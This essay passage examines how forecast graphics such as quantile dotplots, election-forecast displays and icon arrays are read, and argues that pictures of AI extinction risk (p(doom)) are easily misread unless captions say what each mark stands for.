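Designers have developed other displays for events that happen once, such as the arrival of the next bus. Suppose the bus will most likely come in five minutes but could take anywhere from one to nine. A quantile dotplot divides that forecast into, say, 20 equally likely parts and draws one dot for each at the matching arrival time, so the dots pile up around five minutes. In Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a passenger who can accept missing the bus 2 times in 20 counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time the second dot marks.

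*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) compared these dots with a smooth curve. People's probability estimates were only 1 to 3 percentage points more precise with a small number of dots. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) found that dotplots also led to more consistent decisions about when to catch a bus, and worked better than a written description of the uncertainty.

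A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation that shows possible outcomes one at a time. Kay and colleagues cite research in which people judged some probabilities more accurately from such animations than from error bars, but note that viewers who want more precision have to watch for longer. This is a serious drawback for rare events. If an animation of a 10 percent p(doom) drew each future at random, a viewer who watched ten futures would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no extinction.

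The election forecaster FiveThirtyEight introduced a "ballswarm" in 2020 to counter frequent misreadings. It was a cloud of balls showing the range of outcomes in the site's simulations. According to FlowingData, a site about data graphics, the page also favored odds over percentages, which it used sparingly. FiveThirtyEight said the ballswarm communicated the range effectively, but it made that claim in its own entry for a design award.

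Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, tested four forecast displays during the 2022 US midterms. They built a website that forecast the races for governor and recruited 1,327 people from 15 states. Participants answered questions before and after seeing a forecast, and again once the results were in. On 27 October the Georgia page gave the Republican, Brian Kemp, a 73 percent chance of beating Stacey Abrams.

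| Display | What it showed for Georgia | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| One dotplot | 100 dots along a scale of vote share, 73 on Kemp's side | Largest gain in trust after the election, but wide gaps between the parties' supporters |
| Two dotplots | A separate pile of dots for each candidate | Apparently the most confusing, with smaller gaps between the parties' supporters |
| Two shaded bars | The range of vote share each candidate got in 95% of outcomes | Strongest effects overall, including on the intention to vote |
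| Plinko board | 100 balls falling through rows of pegs, as in a television game show | Most positive feelings, though some people found it random or unscientific |

Seeing a forecast raised people's trust in forecasts by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale when it showed a Democrat ahead and by 0.82 when it showed a Republican ahead. Forecasts with a Democrat ahead also made people feel slightly more positive and more surprised. Trust rose again after the election in the 14 states where the favourite won. In Nevada, where the favourite lost, trust was about 0.28 points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been after a correct forecast.

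Before the election, the most common reason people gave for trusting a forecast was that it matched what they already believed. If people treat displays of p(doom) the same way, a clear picture will mostly reassure those who already agree with the estimate.

The experiment did not test whether viewers understood the probability. It also had no group that read the forecast only as text, because the researchers thought they would get less information than the other groups. So it can't show that any of the four displays is clearer than writing "73 percent".

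The interviews they held beforehand matter more for AI. Thirteen people, all already familiar with forecasting websites, thought aloud while looking at draft displays, and 12 of them mistook a mark such as a dot for something real, like a vote, a district or a poll. The team then explained on the displays that one dot was one election outcome and that Kemp won 73 of 100 possible outcomes.

Yang and colleagues could give a definite answer because each dot came from a model. They used the latest polls to simulate 20,000 equally likely outcomes, and the model correctly predicted the winner in 32 of 33 states. Bus forecasts are similarly based on the movements of real buses. A designer who drew 100 dots to show the chance of human extinction from AI would have to choose the number of dark dots herself or use a number that a researcher had chosen.

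### Two graphics of AI futures

When Paul Christiano published his estimates of different kinds of AI disaster, readers charted them. One chart shows his probability as flows that divide among future worlds. Flows suit his figures because some are parts of others. For example, the 22 percent for a takeover splits into 11 percent in which most humans die and 11 percent in which they don't. Readers can see this at a glance, much as they can with counts of women who test positive.

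A lay viewer could still think that a flow labelled "most humans die" represents a share of humanity, or that the whole chart shows the output of a model rather than one man's rough guesses.

Such a chart also has to show something for the remaining 54 percent. One reader objected to treating every future that isn't irreversibly bad as good. A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then fell would be neither irreversibly bad nor good.

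One of the graphics on Globaia's web page *How It Could Go* plots 34 dots, each "a plausible AI future", by how much control humans keep and how well they live. Eight of the dots are routes to an AI takeover. The dots are scenarios that somebody chose to include, and the page does not present them as equally likely, so the share of dots is not a probability. Splitting one takeover scenario into two would raise the share from 8 in 34 to 9 in 35 without changing the danger. Someone who has just learned to read a quantile dotplot would still conclude that a takeover has a chance of 8 in 34, or 24 percent. The page encourages this misreading with the line "most scenarios involve surrendering control".

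Another graphic on the page shows stated p(doom) figures. A mark usually stands for one person's estimate, and its shape shows which of four questions the person was answering, such as whether AI will kill everyone or whether humans will lose control of it. Globaia left out any figure it could not trace to the person's own words. The design is careful, but a viewer could mistake the spread of marks for the margin of error of a single measurement.

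The same chart includes the safety limits that regulators set for other technologies. To compare them, Globaia converts forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks with the formula

1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

where P is the risk by 2100 and p is the risk in each of 75 years. The 3 percent from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament becomes about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the limit of 1 in 10,000 for an existing dam. The formula assumes the same risk every year, which few people who worry about superintelligence believe. Globaia warns that the forecasts and the limits are different kinds of number, but on the chart they share an axis.

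### One array, three captions

Suppose a newspaper wants to illustrate a researcher's p(doom) of exactly 10 percent, and prints this:

```
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
```

The grid means nothing until a caption says what a square is.

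| Caption | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| "Each square is one person in every 100. AI kills the dark ones." | A disaster is certain, and she has a nine-in-ten chance of living through it. |
| "Each square is one run of a computer model. In the dark ones, AI kills everyone." | Either everyone dies or nobody does, and somebody has a model that others can check. |
| "The grid is one researcher's confidence, divided into 100 parts. She puts the dark parts on AI killing everyone." | Either everyone dies or nobody does, and the 10 percent is one person's opinion. |

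If the squares are runs of a model that produces extinction 10 percent of the time, drawing more of them shows more precisely what the model predicts. A set of 100 runs will often contain anywhere from 4 to 16 extinctions, while 10,000 runs will usually put the share between 9.4 and 10.6 percent. If the squares are parts of a researcher's confidence, a grid of 10,000 gives the reader no more information than a grid of 100. The larger grid might still affect the reader, since Galesic and colleagues found that treatments seemed more helpful in grids of 1,000 icons than in grids of 100, although the chances were the same.

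Only the caption about confidence is true of p(doom), and a reader who skips it will see the same picture that goes with the other two captions. The grid is also a poor fit for Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, because ten dark squares would present his lower limit as his estimate.

A designer could replace the squares with 100 small globes and darken ten. Readers would then be unlikely to think that a tenth of people die, but they might take the globes for real planets. A plain bar, one-tenth dark, may be safer because it has no separate units to mistake for people or simulations. The two parts could be labelled "AI kills everyone: 10%" and "AI does not: 90%", with the researcher's name above them. The medical trials give little reason to expect that people would understand a bar less well than a grid.

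Apparently nobody has tested any of these pictures of AI extinction on lay readers. A simple test would show people the grid with one of the three captions, or the bar, and ask how many of every 100 people would be alive if the researcher's fear came true. Anyone who answers 90 after reading the caption about confidence has misread the icons as people.
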